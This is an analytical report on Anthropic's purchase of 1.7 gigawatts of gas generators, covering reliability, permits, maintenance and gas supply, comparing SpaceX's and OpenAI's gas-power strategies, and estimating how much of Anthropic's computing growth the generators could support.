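- At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe had technical problems with backup turbines and cooling equipment, according to The Information.

The Virginia case is the clearest warning for a company that relies on its own plant, because the main power supply failed. It also shows the value of a backup, since the diesel generators took over. The Abilene case is less informative because those turbines were the backup. Latitude Media writes that power swings often cause this kind of trouble, but it doesn't give a cause for each failure.

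All four cases involved turbines, but Anthropic probably bought piston engines. If a 2.5-megawatt engine breaks, a 1.7-gigawatt plant loses about 0.15 percent of its capacity. But a swing in demand affects every running engine at once, so having hundreds of them doesn't prevent the problems it causes. Nobody has published the failure rates needed to compare the two types fairly at AI data centers.

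### Batteries and spare engines

The usual remedy for power swings is a large battery, which can supply or absorb power almost instantly while the generators run at a steadier rate. This combination has become common. Chediak and Ma (2026), in *Data centers are finding a surprising way to deploy batteries*, cite 4.9 gigawatts of announced battery projects beside fossil-fuel generators at data centers and name Caterpillar among the companies with products or partnerships that combine the two.

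Anthropic might need between 400 and 850 megawatts of batteries. The lower figure is based on GW Ranch, an off-grid project in West Texas that plans 1.8 gigawatts of batteries for 7.65 gigawatts of gas generation. The higher figure is based on data center customers of Liberty Energy, a power supplier, who on average install half as much battery capacity as gas capacity. The batteries may be part of the roughly $2.2 billion more that Anthropic could have to spend on a finished plant.

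Batteries can't easily replace the engines altogether, because a breaker needs a surge of current to detect a short circuit and cut the power. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current, but the electronics in a battery system limit its current to about twice the normal level.

Spare generators cover breakdowns, but if a fifth of Anthropic's capacity is in reserve or under repair at any time, about $680 million of the purchase price pays for generators that aren't producing power.

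Even with spares, an off-grid site may have more outages than one on the grid. The average US grid supplies power about 99.93 percent of the time, or all but about six hours a year. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects that plan for 99 or 99.9 percent, which means about 88 or 9 hours a year without power. At $22 billion a year, Anthropic would earn about $2.5 million an hour from the computers, so going from six hours to 88 would cost it around $200 million a year if every outage shut down the whole site. A $2 rise in the price of gas would cost about as much.

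Some companies promise much higher reliability. An executive at the pipeline company Williams told a conference that batteries help its plants reach 99.999 percent, or about five minutes of outages a year. Williams was still building those plants, so this figure is a target. Anthropic may not need to pay for that level of reliability, because data center designers are accepting more interruptions to save money and a training run can restart from a saved copy.

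### Who will run the plant

Building an engine plant requires many electricians and millwrights (mechanics who install and align heavy machinery). The data center beside it requires the same workers, so Anthropic's two projects could compete for them. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the United States will be short 288,000 data center construction workers in 2027. Building an engine plant does not, however, require boilermakers, a scarce trade that large steam plants depend on.

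The engines will need maintenance after the plant opens. In Caterpillar's example, an engine needs a top-end overhaul, mainly of the cylinder heads and valves, after 20,000 running hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. At 80 percent use, an engine would reach its first overhaul in just under three years. If Anthropic has 680 engines of 2.5 megawatts each, its mechanics would have to do about 240 top-end overhauls a year, or four to five a week, on top of routine servicing and unexpected repairs.

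Latitude Media has heard that large power companies are getting more calls from data center developers who have broken their turbines and have no maintenance staff to fix them. Sheldon Kimber, who runs Intersect, Google's power developer, told the newsletter that it was "absolutely absurd" how many inexperienced teams were entering the business. Kimber competes with some of those teams, but his complaint fits the reports of equipment trouble.

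Anthropic makes AI models, so its simplest solution is to hire a specialist operator that guarantees an agreed amount of power and pays a penalty if it falls short. Anthropic would then depend on that operator, though it could replace a bad one more easily than a utility. It would have less choice of suppliers for parts, many of which may be available only from Caterpillar.

### Permits and neighbors

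An air permit can limit how much a company may use generators it already owns. To stay under the 250-ton limit, a developer can accept a legal cap on the plant's fuel or running hours. At the emission rate used earlier, 1.7 gigawatts of generators at a single site could then produce only about 15 percent of their maximum annual output, far too little for a data center's main power supply. Unless Anthropic spread the engines across several sites, it would have to go through the full federal review or clean the exhaust much more thoroughly.

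A cap is also hard to raise. If the owner later wants to run the plant more, regulators review it as if it were new. Setting the cap very close to the limit can also cause problems. In New Mexico, state officials decided that they could not enforce a cap for Project Jupiter that was about one ton below the limit, so the developer lowered it to 245 tons.

The rules vary widely by location. In areas that fail a federal air standard, a large new source of pollution has to pay for cuts of 1.1 to 1.5 tons elsewhere in the area for each ton it will emit. Virginia requires a permit for anything that emits more than 40 tons of nitrogen oxides. Federal rules exempt portable piston engines that stay at a site for less than 12 months, so Anthropic could conceivably start some engines early, but it couldn't keep them there permanently under this exemption.

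Local opposition adds another risk. The election website Ballotpedia found that majorities favored tighter limits in at least 46 of about 50 local data center ballot measures in 2026, according to EconoTimes. The law firm Troutman (2026) sees off-grid data centers as a hopeful development for an industry that faces strong local resistance. Off-grid data centers remove one common grievance because they don't share the grid with their neighbors, but they also put engines and exhaust near those neighbors.

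Cleaner equipment doesn't always satisfy opponents. Project Jupiter's developer cut expected nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92 percent by switching from turbines to fuel cells. The New Mexico Supreme Court still paused the new permit proceedings in August 2026 and refused in September to let them resume. In Ohio, the city of Hilliard appealed an air permit for a much smaller fuel cell plant at an Amazon data center.

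Texas has been far more willing to grant permits. Chediak and Ma report that GW Ranch received the largest air pollution permit ever granted in the United States, and its planned gas plant is 4.5 times the size of Anthropic's order. Permits are therefore a much smaller obstacle if the generators are going to West Texas rather than Virginia.

### What contracts and a grid connection can fix

Supporters of on-site power reply that companies can manage most of these risks. In *On-site Power for Data Centers Series*, a guide from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, Garbien, Pogue and colleagues (2025) argue that on-site generation makes a data center less exposed to swings in electricity prices. With gas generators, Anthropic would face swings in gas prices instead. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because gas plants often set the price of electricity on US grids, so grid customers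 also pay more when gas is expensive.

Anthropic could hedge against rising gas prices, for example by buying futures contracts that fix the price of some of its gas in advance. A hedge based on a national price works less well when a local pipeline fills up, because the local price can then rise even if the national price doesn't. A long-term contract with a nearby gas producer would give better protection. Since Anthropic can afford large price rises, price is the easiest of these risks for it to tolerate.

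A hedge doesn't guarantee delivery when a pipeline is full. Anthropic needs firm delivery contracts for that, and because these specify where the gas will go, it can't sign one until it knows the site. It may already have chosen a site privately. A pipeline application or gas contract for one of its campuses would be good evidence that the generators will have fuel when they arrive.

Connecting to the grid later, as xAI did at Colossus 1, would help with both gas supply problems and generator breakdowns. A partial connection is another option. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 1,000-megawatt data center with 1,200 megawatts of its own generation and permission to draw 250 megawatts from the grid. It would need much less from the utility than a site without generators, and could keep about a quarter of its computers running if its gas supply failed.

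Anthropic has made such connections somewhat easier to negotiate. It has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need, and it is investing in systems that reduce their power use when demand on the grid is high. On-site generators could let a site draw less from the grid without slowing its computers. In return, the utility or grid operator regains some control over the site. In two Texas projects that share existing power plants with the grid, the data centers must cut their use or switch to backup power when the grid operator orders it.

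Anthropic would be more independent with both a full-size grid connection and its own plant, because it could keep its computers running if either the utility or the pipeline failed. But it would still have to wait for the utility to provide that connection, and until then the site depends on its gas supply.

Batteries, spare engines and a good operator can probably reduce the mechanical risks to an acceptable level, and Anthropic can afford all of them. Pipeline capacity and permits are harder to secure with money, because landowners, regulators, courts and neighbors can delay them. Both depend mainly on where Anthropic puts the generators, which it hasn't said.

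## How SpaceX and OpenAI approach gas power

SpaceX and OpenAI also use gas to power AI data centers, and the locations of their main sites are public. Their experience gives some idea of what Anthropic can expect from its generators. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has acquired his AI company xAI and now builds its own data centers and buys turbines for them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, mostly leaves the power plants to its partners.

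### SpaceX's "Bring Your Own Power" strategy

Musk's strategy is to "Bring Your Own Power", according to Business Report's *As AI power demand soars, Musk turns to natural gas*, a summary of an August 2026 Wall Street Journal article. SpaceX is installing its own turbines and power plants because connecting large projects to the grid can take years, while gas can provide power around the clock much sooner.

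SpaceX gave a broader reason in the S-1 it filed in May 2026, before its own share sale. It wants to own as much of its AI business as it can, and wrote that owning the computing infrastructure makes training cheaper and faster and "eliminates external bottlenecks". This is close to what Fortune called AI autonomy. Anthropic has made no similar claim about its generators.

SpaceX has since been more cautious. Its third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists "sufficient power" among the things its expansion depends on, along with chips and other critical components. This is a standard warning and doesn't mean SpaceX is short of power, but it contradicts the idea that ownership has removed every bottleneck.

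SpaceX relies heavily on mobile turbines, which arrive on trailers and can start before a permanent plant is ready. Once the permanent supply is ready, the company can move the turbines to its next site. SpaceX brought the first group of computers at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, online in 122 days, partly by reusing an existing building.

Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) write in the SemiAnalysis article *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX now builds so fast that it often chooses a power supply after construction has started. It finished one building in Memphis in about five months, and they expect the next one, just across the state line in Mississippi, to take about four.

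Anthropic seems to be working in the opposite order from SpaceX, since it has generators on the way but has not announced a site. It risks having generators but no data center to power, while SpaceX risks having a finished data center without enough power. Anthropic's mistake would cost less, because the power plant accounts for at most a tenth of the investment in a site.

SpaceX is also installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, its second Memphis-area data center. Fully charged, they could supply one gigawatt for almost six hours. Smoothing the rapid power swings of AI computers takes far less stored energy, so SpaceX probably also wants the batteries to cover generator failures or periods of high demand.

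### The turbines in SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX disclosed several turbine purchases in its S-1. On 30 April 2026 it agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile gas turbines and related equipment, Gizmodo reported. In the first three months of the year it had signed agreements for a further $925 million of turbines, with purchases running through 2029. It didn't name the sellers.

Reports differ slightly on the size of the earlier agreements. Particle.news' *SpaceX Discloses $2.8 Billion Gas‑Turbine Buy as Turbine Lawsuit and EPA Ruling* puts them at about $805 million, for a total of $2.8 billion. The Next Web gives the same total, while Gizmodo's figures add up to about $2.9 billion. In both versions, the $2 billion agreement is by far the largest.

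The Next Web contrasts these purchases with SpaceX's pitch to investors, which features terawatts (thousands of gigawatts) of solar power in space. It also notes that Tesla, Musk's electric car company, sells solar equipment, but the prospectus barely mentions it as a power supplier. SpaceX can reasonably answer that it needs electricity now and that solar data centers in space are a long-term project. But agreements that run through 2029 suggest that it expects to need gas for several more years.

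### Who bought APR Energy

In July 2026, news outlets discovered that Musk had bought APR Energy, which supplies mobile power plants. *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company* (Morales, 2026) relied on a document from the Federal Trade Commission, which reviews large acquisitions. Nobody had announced the deal, and the $1 billion price is an estimate. APR owns trailer-mounted gas and diesel turbines that can together produce more than a gigawatt.

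The FTC document named Musk as the buyer, not SpaceX. However, the FTC's merger notices normally name whoever ultimately controls the buyer, and Musk controls SpaceX, so he could have bought APR personally or through one of his companies. On the public evidence, it is safest to call APR Musk's company. Morales nonetheless treated the purchase as an expansion by SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, and Washenko (2026), in *Elon Musk bought a gas turbine company*, thought APR was likely to become a direct source of power for its data centers.

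If Musk owns APR personally, SpaceX would have to rent or buy the turbines from its chief executive. He is unlikely to refuse, but SpaceX's other shareholders would have an interest in the price. SpaceX would also not own all of the power supporting its growth.

Business Report describes APR as a turbine manufacturer, but Morales describes it as a company that owns and supplies turbines. APR gives Musk an existing fleet rather than a way to make more turbines. The fleet may be more useful in the short term because he doesn't have to wait for turbines to be built.

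The price was also low. Musk paid $1 billion for a little over a gigawatt, or at most about $1,000 per kilowatt, half of what Anthropic is paying. The comparison makes Musk's deal look somewhat better than it was, because APR's machines are not new and some burn diesel, and Anthropic's price includes engineering and construction.

### Whether Anthropic's purchase is the largest

The Financial Times called Anthropic's deal the largest known purchase of its kind by an AI company. SpaceX's purchases are the obvious test.

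| Purchase | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's generators from OnePWR | $3.4 billion |
| SpaceX's mobile turbines, April 2026 | about $2 billion |
| SpaceX's earlier turbine agreements | $0.8–0.9 billion |
| APR Energy, bought by Musk | about $1 billion (estimate) |

Anthropic's purchase is the largest single one by a wide margin. But SpaceX's agreements and the APR purchase total between $3.8 billion and $3.9 billion, so Musk and SpaceX together have spent or committed more than Anthropic did with OnePWR. The Financial Times' description is therefore right about the single transaction, though it would probably be wrong as a ranking of companies.

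Even the single purchases aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic's $3.4 billion also covers installation and perhaps a premium to OnePWR. But SpaceX's $2 billion order would be the larger equipment purchase only if those extras came to more than $1.4 billion, or about 41 percent of Anthropic's price, which seems unlikely.

Capacity is harder to compare because SpaceX's order has no published figure in gigawatts. $2 billion would buy 1 to 1.2 gigawatts at the installed prices SemiAnalysis gave last December for turbines adapted from jet engines. It would buy about 2 gigawatts, more than Anthropic's 1.7, at the price Musk paid for APR. New turbines should cost more than APR's used ones, so the lower estimate is probably closer.

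The ranking also depends on whether Google counts as an AI company. SemiAnalysis reports that Google will deploy 900 megawatts of fuel cells and more than a gigawatt of large Mitsubishi turbines in Wyoming, and another 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County, Texas. The Wyoming equipment alone would have more capacity than Anthropic's order. But a developer may be buying the equipment, with Google buying only the power, in which case the Financial Times' claim would stand. Meta's projects are smaller. According to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*, it has 400 megawatts of gas plants under construction in Ohio and plans 366 megawatts from more than 800 small generators in Texas.

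### SpaceX's targets for 2027

SpaceX needs far more power than these purchases can provide. Its data centers drew 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1 gigawatt in March 2026, according to its S-1. By August, Business Report put the figure at roughly 2 gigawatts and expected about 10, possibly 15, by the end of 2027.

On 20 October, SpaceX raised its target to 13 gigawatts or more by the end of 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, calculated from the company's figures that meeting this target would cost at least $225 billion in 2027. SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, not counting marketable securities, so it will need to raise or earn much more. The speakers on the call were more confident about some steps toward the target than others, so investors have reason not to treat 13 gigawatts as a firm schedule.

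Knuhtsen and colleagues are more optimistic. They count 3.6 gigawatts under construction and say they have identified sites for more than 9. They think 13 gigawatts is possible, although it would mean building about as much in a year and a half as Google has built since 1999. SemiAnalysis publicly backed SpaceX's earlier target, so it has some stake in being right, but satellite images of buildings going up are better evidence than a target.

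Even by their count, power supply lags behind data center construction, with more than 8 gigawatts of supply under Musk's management and more than 9 gigawatts of data centers coming online. The true gap may be wider, because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators. Some of the 8 gigawatts may also belong to Musk's other companies, since the figure covers everything he manages.

The 1.7 gigawatts Anthropic will control is about a fifth of SpaceX's supply, but SpaceX doesn't yet have enough power for its own plans.

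### The dispute over the Memphis turbines

SpaceX runs 69 gas turbines in Mississippi, near the Tennessee border, to power its Colossus data centers. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that it was running dozens of turbines without the required air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center is also part of the legal challenge, and both groups want a court order against the turbines' use. The Environmental Protection Agency had concluded earlier that year that xAI had broken federal law by operating turbines, according to Particle.news.

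According to an estimate in *SpaceX оставит спорные газовые турбины ещё на год*, a report by Darth Sahara (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT, the turbines can emit more than 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. That is eight times the 250-ton level at which a new plant normally faces a full federal review.

SpaceX says it doesn't need permits because the turbines remain on their trailers. According to Particle.news' *SpaceX Discloses $2.8 Billion Gas‑Turbine Buy as Regulators and Civil Rights Groups*, the company argues that mobile equipment may run for up to a year without a permit for a stationary source. Regulators and some states disagree. Darth Sahara writes that federal rules require permits for turbines above a certain size in permanent use, even if they are on trailers.

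The company's timetable makes its defense harder to sustain. SpaceX said around the beginning of August that it would remove all 69 turbines by July 2027. Any turbine that was running when the NAACP sued and stays until then will have been there for about 15 months, longer than the year that xAI's argument allows. SpaceX might avoid this by swapping turbines between sites, but a court might see the turbines at each site as one permanent power plant with changing parts.

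In July, the Justice Department backed SpaceX in the court case, arguing that the turbines matter for national, economic and energy security. That doesn't undo the EPA's finding, but it makes federal enforcement look much less likely. The case was still open and the turbines were still running when SpaceX announced its removal plan.

The permanent replacement is a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant, now under construction. It will have 41 turbines of 16.48 to 50 megawatts each. If SpaceX uses only the smallest and largest sizes, it will need about 25 of the smallest and 16 of the largest. The turbines in the permit documents differ from the machines now in use. Darth Sahara reports that APR's fleet won't be part of the plant, so Musk may have another large project in mind for the fleet.

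Neighbors of the Colossus sites complain about noise as well as air pollution. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Musk is trying to buy hundreds of homes nearby, partly to settle the noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

SpaceX has been able to use the turbines throughout the dispute, so its approach has worked so far. But a judge could still order it to stop, which would leave its computers short of power until the new plant opened. That could also affect SpaceX's customers, including Anthropic, which rents computing capacity at both Colossus sites.

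Anthropic would have a stronger legal case than xAI for starting some of its generators early if they are piston engines, because the federal exemption for portable equipment covers those. xAI has tried to claim similar treatment for turbines.

### What OpenAI has said about gas

OpenAI's best-known statement on gas comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that in the short term the future of powering AI "probably looks like more natural gas". DeSmog's *OpenAI’s New Energy Chief Is a Trump Administration Natural Gas Evangelist* (2025) quotes the remark and criticises OpenAI for hiring an energy chief who had promoted gas in the Trump administration.

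Altman's statement was a forecast about AI in general, qualified by "short term" and "probably". He did not commit to building gas plants or promise to stop using them later. OpenAI's actions since then fit the forecast well.

OpenAI's more recent policy statements mainly concern the public grid and electricity bills. In January 2026, the company pledged that its data centers would not shift energy costs to residents, a week after Microsoft made a similar promise. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026) links the pledge to Stargate, OpenAI's program to build 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. At the time, OpenAI had planned more than half of that capacity.

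OpenAI added to its commitments in early November, a few days before the Financial Times revealed Anthropic's purchase. In *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, published on 2 November, the company said it would work with utilities so that its future campuses can use less electricity when the grid is under strain, such as during a cold snap or a heat wave. Three days later, it introduced promises to local communities and a policy blueprint in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that the promises include paying the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure.

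Geman (2026) points out in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* that OpenAI's promise to pay covers only future campuses it owns and operates, and its promise to cut demand covers only those it directly develops. Other companies are developing OpenAI's main gas-powered sites, and work on them began before November. OpenAI could apply the same standards there, but its commitments don't require it to.

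A promise to use less grid power also means little at an off-grid site, which uses none. At a campus with both a grid connection and gas generators, OpenAI could keep the promise by switching to its generators during a grid emergency. That would relieve strain on the grid but expose nearby residents to more exhaust.

### Who owns the plants at OpenAI's sites

At Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site, the developer Crusoe bought the gas equipment. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe applied for the plant's permit five months before Stargate was announced. Texas approved the 360-megawatt plant in six days. Crusoe ordered ten GE Vernova turbines in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025. It chose a type based on jet engines because waits for the large turbines that utilities use had grown to as long as seven years.

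Together, the 29 turbines can produce more than a gigawatt, or about 35 megawatts each. The first ten would therefore produce about as much as the Abilene permit allows. The other 19 would need further permits or another site.

The Abilene campus depends mainly on the grid, and its gas plant gives OpenAI some protection if the grid fails. The campus is meant to reach 1.2 gigawatts, more than three times the output of the permitted plant, and The Information has described the turbines as backup equipment. DeSmog's description of them as off-grid is therefore misleading for the campus as a whole.

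The campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is a much closer match for what Anthropic might build. It is off-grid and has over 2.1 gigawatts of gas engines. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis expected it to start operating imminently. Ownership of the engines is less clear than at Abilene, but OpenAI normally leaves power equipment to others, so the most likely owner is the campus developer or a specialist power supplier.

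At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, OpenAI will use a campus that Oracle is developing. The project's developer applied for the air permits and switched from turbines to fuel cells, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't own the plant there either. The fuel cells will still run on natural gas.

Oracle has tried to reduce the opposition by promising 2 gigawatts of renewable energy for New Mexico (Darth Sahara, *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико*, September 2026). The campus will still run on gas. Solar and wind farms produce their full output only part of the time, so 2 gigawatts of them would supply much less electricity over a year than 2 gigawatts of fuel cells. The solar and wind farms could reduce emissions elsewhere in the state, but they wouldn't help people who object to a gas plant near their homes.

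Two more projects follow the same pattern. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, plans to build and pay for generation and storage that will supply most of the power for a Stargate campus in Milam County, Texas. It is also due to operate a $33 billion, 9.2-gigawatt gas plant in Pike County, Ohio. In June, OpenAI was in talks to lease a data center there, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease OH Data Center* (2026). The Ohio plant would have more than five times the capacity of Anthropic's order, but OpenAI would be a tenant at the site.

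One US senator treated these plants as OpenAI's responsibility anyway. In a letter to Altman dated 13 March (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2026), the senator asked about plans to power data centers in New Mexico, Texas and Ohio with new gas plants, and warned about pollution from 13 gigawatts of projects. That total is a poor measure of OpenAI's gas capacity, because the Ohio plant accounts for 9.2 gigawatts of it and the 1.2 gigawatts listed for Abilene is the size of the whole campus, not of its gas plant.

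The letter shows that leaving ownership to partners doesn't protect OpenAI from political pressure over gas. This arrangement does spare the company from buying turbines, hiring mechanics and applying for permits, but OpenAI has to rely on its partners' schedules.

Cleanview concluded that Stargate data centers were taking longer and costing more than those of OpenAI's competitors. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Colossus 2 is adding 2 gigawatts, nearly the size of two Abilene campuses, in just under a year. SpaceX's ownership of turbines may explain some of the difference, but the company also controls its own construction and has run turbines without the permits that the EPA says it needed. Both save time regardless of who owns the equipment.

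### The three companies compared

Anthropic's purchase from OnePWR looks more like SpaceX's approach than OpenAI's, because Anthropic is paying for the machines itself.

| | Anthropic (OnePWR order) | SpaceX | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the equipment | Anthropic | SpaceX, for the turbines in its prospectus; Musk or a Musk company, for APR's fleet | Mostly partners, such as Crusoe at Abilene |
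| Who runs it | Not announced | xAI, now part of SpaceX, near Memphis | Mostly partners, such as SB Energy in Ohio |
| Gas capacity | 1.7 GW on order | 1.2 GW plant under construction, 69 temporary turbines, and over 1 GW of gas and diesel turbines at APR | 0.36 GW at Abilene, over 2.1 GW at Shackelford, and other sites in development |
| Grid connection | Not announced | Yes at Colossus 1, added after it opened | Yes at Abilene, no at Shackelford |
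| Stated reason | None for this purchase | Gas is faster than waiting for the grid | Altman expected AI to need more gas in the short term |

The purchase is unusual even for Anthropic. At its largest Texas campus and in its deal with Enchanted Rock, Anthropic relies on outside developers and suppliers, much as OpenAI does. It first planned to do the same with OnePWR by buying only the electricity. OnePWR's lack of money may explain the change better than a decision to copy SpaceX.

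Owning generators is also less useful to Anthropic than to SpaceX, which builds its own data centers and can send a turbine to whichever building is ready first. Anthropic usually leases buildings from several landlords, and each would have to agree to accept the generators and prepare a site for them. Anthropic could make this a condition of new leases, which should be easier while landlords are struggling to find power themselves.

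If Anthropic hands the generators to a developer to run, its position will be closer to OpenAI's, because it will depend on that developer for daily power. As the owner, though, Anthropic could negotiate for the right to take the generators back if the project failed. OpenAI would have no such right over Crusoe's turbines unless its contract gave it one.

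## How much of Anthropic's computing growth the generators can supply

Anthropic's 1.7 gigawatts of generators will probably support about 1.1 gigawatts of computers. The company has contracts for roughly 15 gigawatts, so the generators could power about 7 percent of that. Its other gas projects raise the share, but most of the electricity will still come from utilities, usually through a cloud company or landlord that holds the grid connection.

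### Anthropic's capacity by year

The most detailed yearly figures come from Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction. Parekh relayed them in October, when even the 2026 figure was a projection.

| Year | Anthropic's capacity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 GW | |
| 2026 | 5 GW | 3.6 GW |
| 2027 | 9.5 GW | 4.5 GW |
| 2028 | over 15 GW | over 5.5 GW |

Anthropic's spending gives a rough check on the first two. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. That leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter, or about $13 billion a year. SemiAnalysis estimates that a cloud company earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, Anthropic was paying for 1.1 to 1.3 gigawatts early this year, so the 2025 figure of 1.4 looks about right.

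The 2026 figure of 5 gigawatts may be a little high. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter computing expense at $9.9 billion, which would pay for 3.3 to 3.9 gigawatts at the same prices. But $5.0 billion of that was for short-term rentals, which Anthropic told investors cost significantly more than its long contracts, so the real capacity was probably nearer 3 gigawatts. Anthropic could still reach 5 gigawatts by the end of December, because its computing expense grew by 77 percent that quarter. Measured AI may also be counting all the power Anthropic's sites draw, not just IT capacity, which would make 5 gigawatts easier to reach.

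Less evidence is available to check Measured AI's 2027 figure. In its article on the generator purchase, ServerNews forecast more than 3.5 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2026 and the same amount in 2027. If both are additions to the 1.4 gigawatts of 2025, Anthropic would have at least 8.4 gigawatts in 2027, about a gigawatt less than Measured AI projects.

Contracts already exist to cover the 2028 figure of "over 15" gigawatts. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) cites a count by The Information of 14.8 gigawatts signed since October 2025, plus 1 to 2 gigawatts that an anonymous source says Anthropic had reserved earlier. The total is about 16 or 17 gigawatts.

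However, Better Data Center Project could match only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of the contracted capacity to particular sites. Some of the rest may start well after 2028, since Forlini reports that Anthropic has signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of computing that begins between 2028 and 2031.

Other contracts may never start. By value, almost a quarter of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as the supplier raising money, or include a right to cancel. Cape Fear Advisors notes that a $34.9 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. But *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026), a case study of Anthropic for the research group Epoch AI, concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

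Anthropic will therefore have 15 gigawatts in 2028 if nearly all of its suppliers deliver on time. At most 9.6 gigawatts of capacity has a known site, and the generators could support about 11 percent of that amount.

### From generators to computers

Dividing 1.7 by 15 also gives about 11 percent, but that compares the generators' maximum output with data center capacity. A fairer comparison excludes reserve generators and the power that never reaches a chip.

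Suppose the generators are the only power supply for their site and the operator keeps 20 percent of them in reserve, leaving 1.36 gigawatts. If the site needs 1.25 watts for every watt its computers use, because of cooling and electrical losses, that leaves about 1.1 gigawatts for the computers.

Both assumptions could be wrong, and the result changes as follows.

| Generators in reserve | 1.15 watts per watt of computing | 1.25 watts | 1.35 watts |
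|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.3 GW | 1.2 GW | 1.1 GW |
| 20 percent | 1.2 GW | 1.1 GW | 1.0 GW |
| 30 percent | 1.0 GW | 1.0 GW | 0.9 GW |

Real projects fall within this range. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County has about 1.5 gigawatts of engines per gigawatt of computing, a ratio that would give Anthropic 1.1 gigawatts of computing. Holbrook and colleagues list 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells for 1.3 gigawatts of computing at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which would give Anthropic 0.9 gigawatts. The Hut 8 campus in Louisiana draws 330 megawatts to run 245 megawatts of computers, or about 1.35 watts per watt of computing, so the right-hand column may be the best guide for a hot climate.

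How Anthropic uses the generators matters more than either assumption. If a site also has a grid connection that can cover breakdowns, it needs no spare engines, and 1.7 gigawatts of generators could power almost 1.4 gigawatts of computers. If the generators only back up the grid, they add no computing capacity in normal operation.

The generators could also help Anthropic get grid power sooner. Parekh relays a suggestion from two analysis firms that AI data centers offer to stop drawing grid power for a few peak hours a year in return for an earlier connection. Anthropic could make that offer and run its computers on the generators during those hours. If utilities asked data centers to cut their grid use by only a quarter, 1.7 gigawatts of generators could cover the shortfall at up to 6.8 gigawatts of data centers. That is the most growth the purchase could conceivably support, and it would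 require cooperative utilities and generators spread over many sites. Anthropic has announced nothing that suggests such a plan.

If the generators total 1.1 gigawatts, which is the more likely case, they would supply a small part of Anthropic's computing growth. According to Measured AI's figures, Anthropic will add at least 10 gigawatts between 2026 and 2028, or more than 0.4 gigawatts a month. The whole order, delivered over two years, would cover about two and a half months of that growth.

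Still, 1.1 gigawatts is almost 80 percent of the computing capacity Anthropic had in 2025. Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 gigawatts of IT capacity in the United States to be running on behind-the-meter power by the end of this year, so this order alone could support more than a third as much.

### Who supplies power for the rest

Anthropic does not directly buy the electricity for most of its computing. Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, include the power in the rental. Parekh counts more than a dozen other cloud providers and data center firms among Anthropic's suppliers.

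Several of these are current or former bitcoin miners, including TeraWulf, IREN and Riot Platforms, which signed a $9 billion deal with Anthropic in August. They are attractive mainly because they already have the right to draw power from the grid. Many of their sites are old aluminum smelters, abandoned hydrogen projects or land near wind and solar farms, which the big cloud companies had overlooked or turned down.

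Renting from such a company also avoids the queue for grid connections, and so far Anthropic has relied on it far more than on its own generators. The tenant needs no air permit or gas contract, and the landlord deals with the utility. But such sites are limited, and OpenAI and others want them too.

Some of the growth is also abroad, where the generators are unlikely to go. Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026) describes a 1.4-gigawatt campus that Anthropic is leasing in Australia, which is about the largest the Caterpillar order could power. The campus received federal environmental clearance on 24 November, but QGC, a Shell-owned gas company, has asked the local council to delay it until QGC's gas operations are protected.

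### The SpaceX contracts

SpaceX is the supplier that Anthropic could lose fastest, because either company can end their agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic began renting more than 300 megawatts at the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis in May 2026, according to Verdict, and soon expanded the deal to Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after paying less in May and June 2026, according to the terms that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted from SpaceX's S-1, which also include the notice period. The payments total nearly $45 billion over three years (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

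The rental has since grown. By October, Anthropic had signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, Forlini reports. Cape Fear Advisors read the amended S-1 as describing two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. Neither side can give notice until an initial period ends, in January 2027 for the first agreement and in March for the second. SpaceX could therefore stop supplying computing under the first agreement by early April and under both by the end of May.

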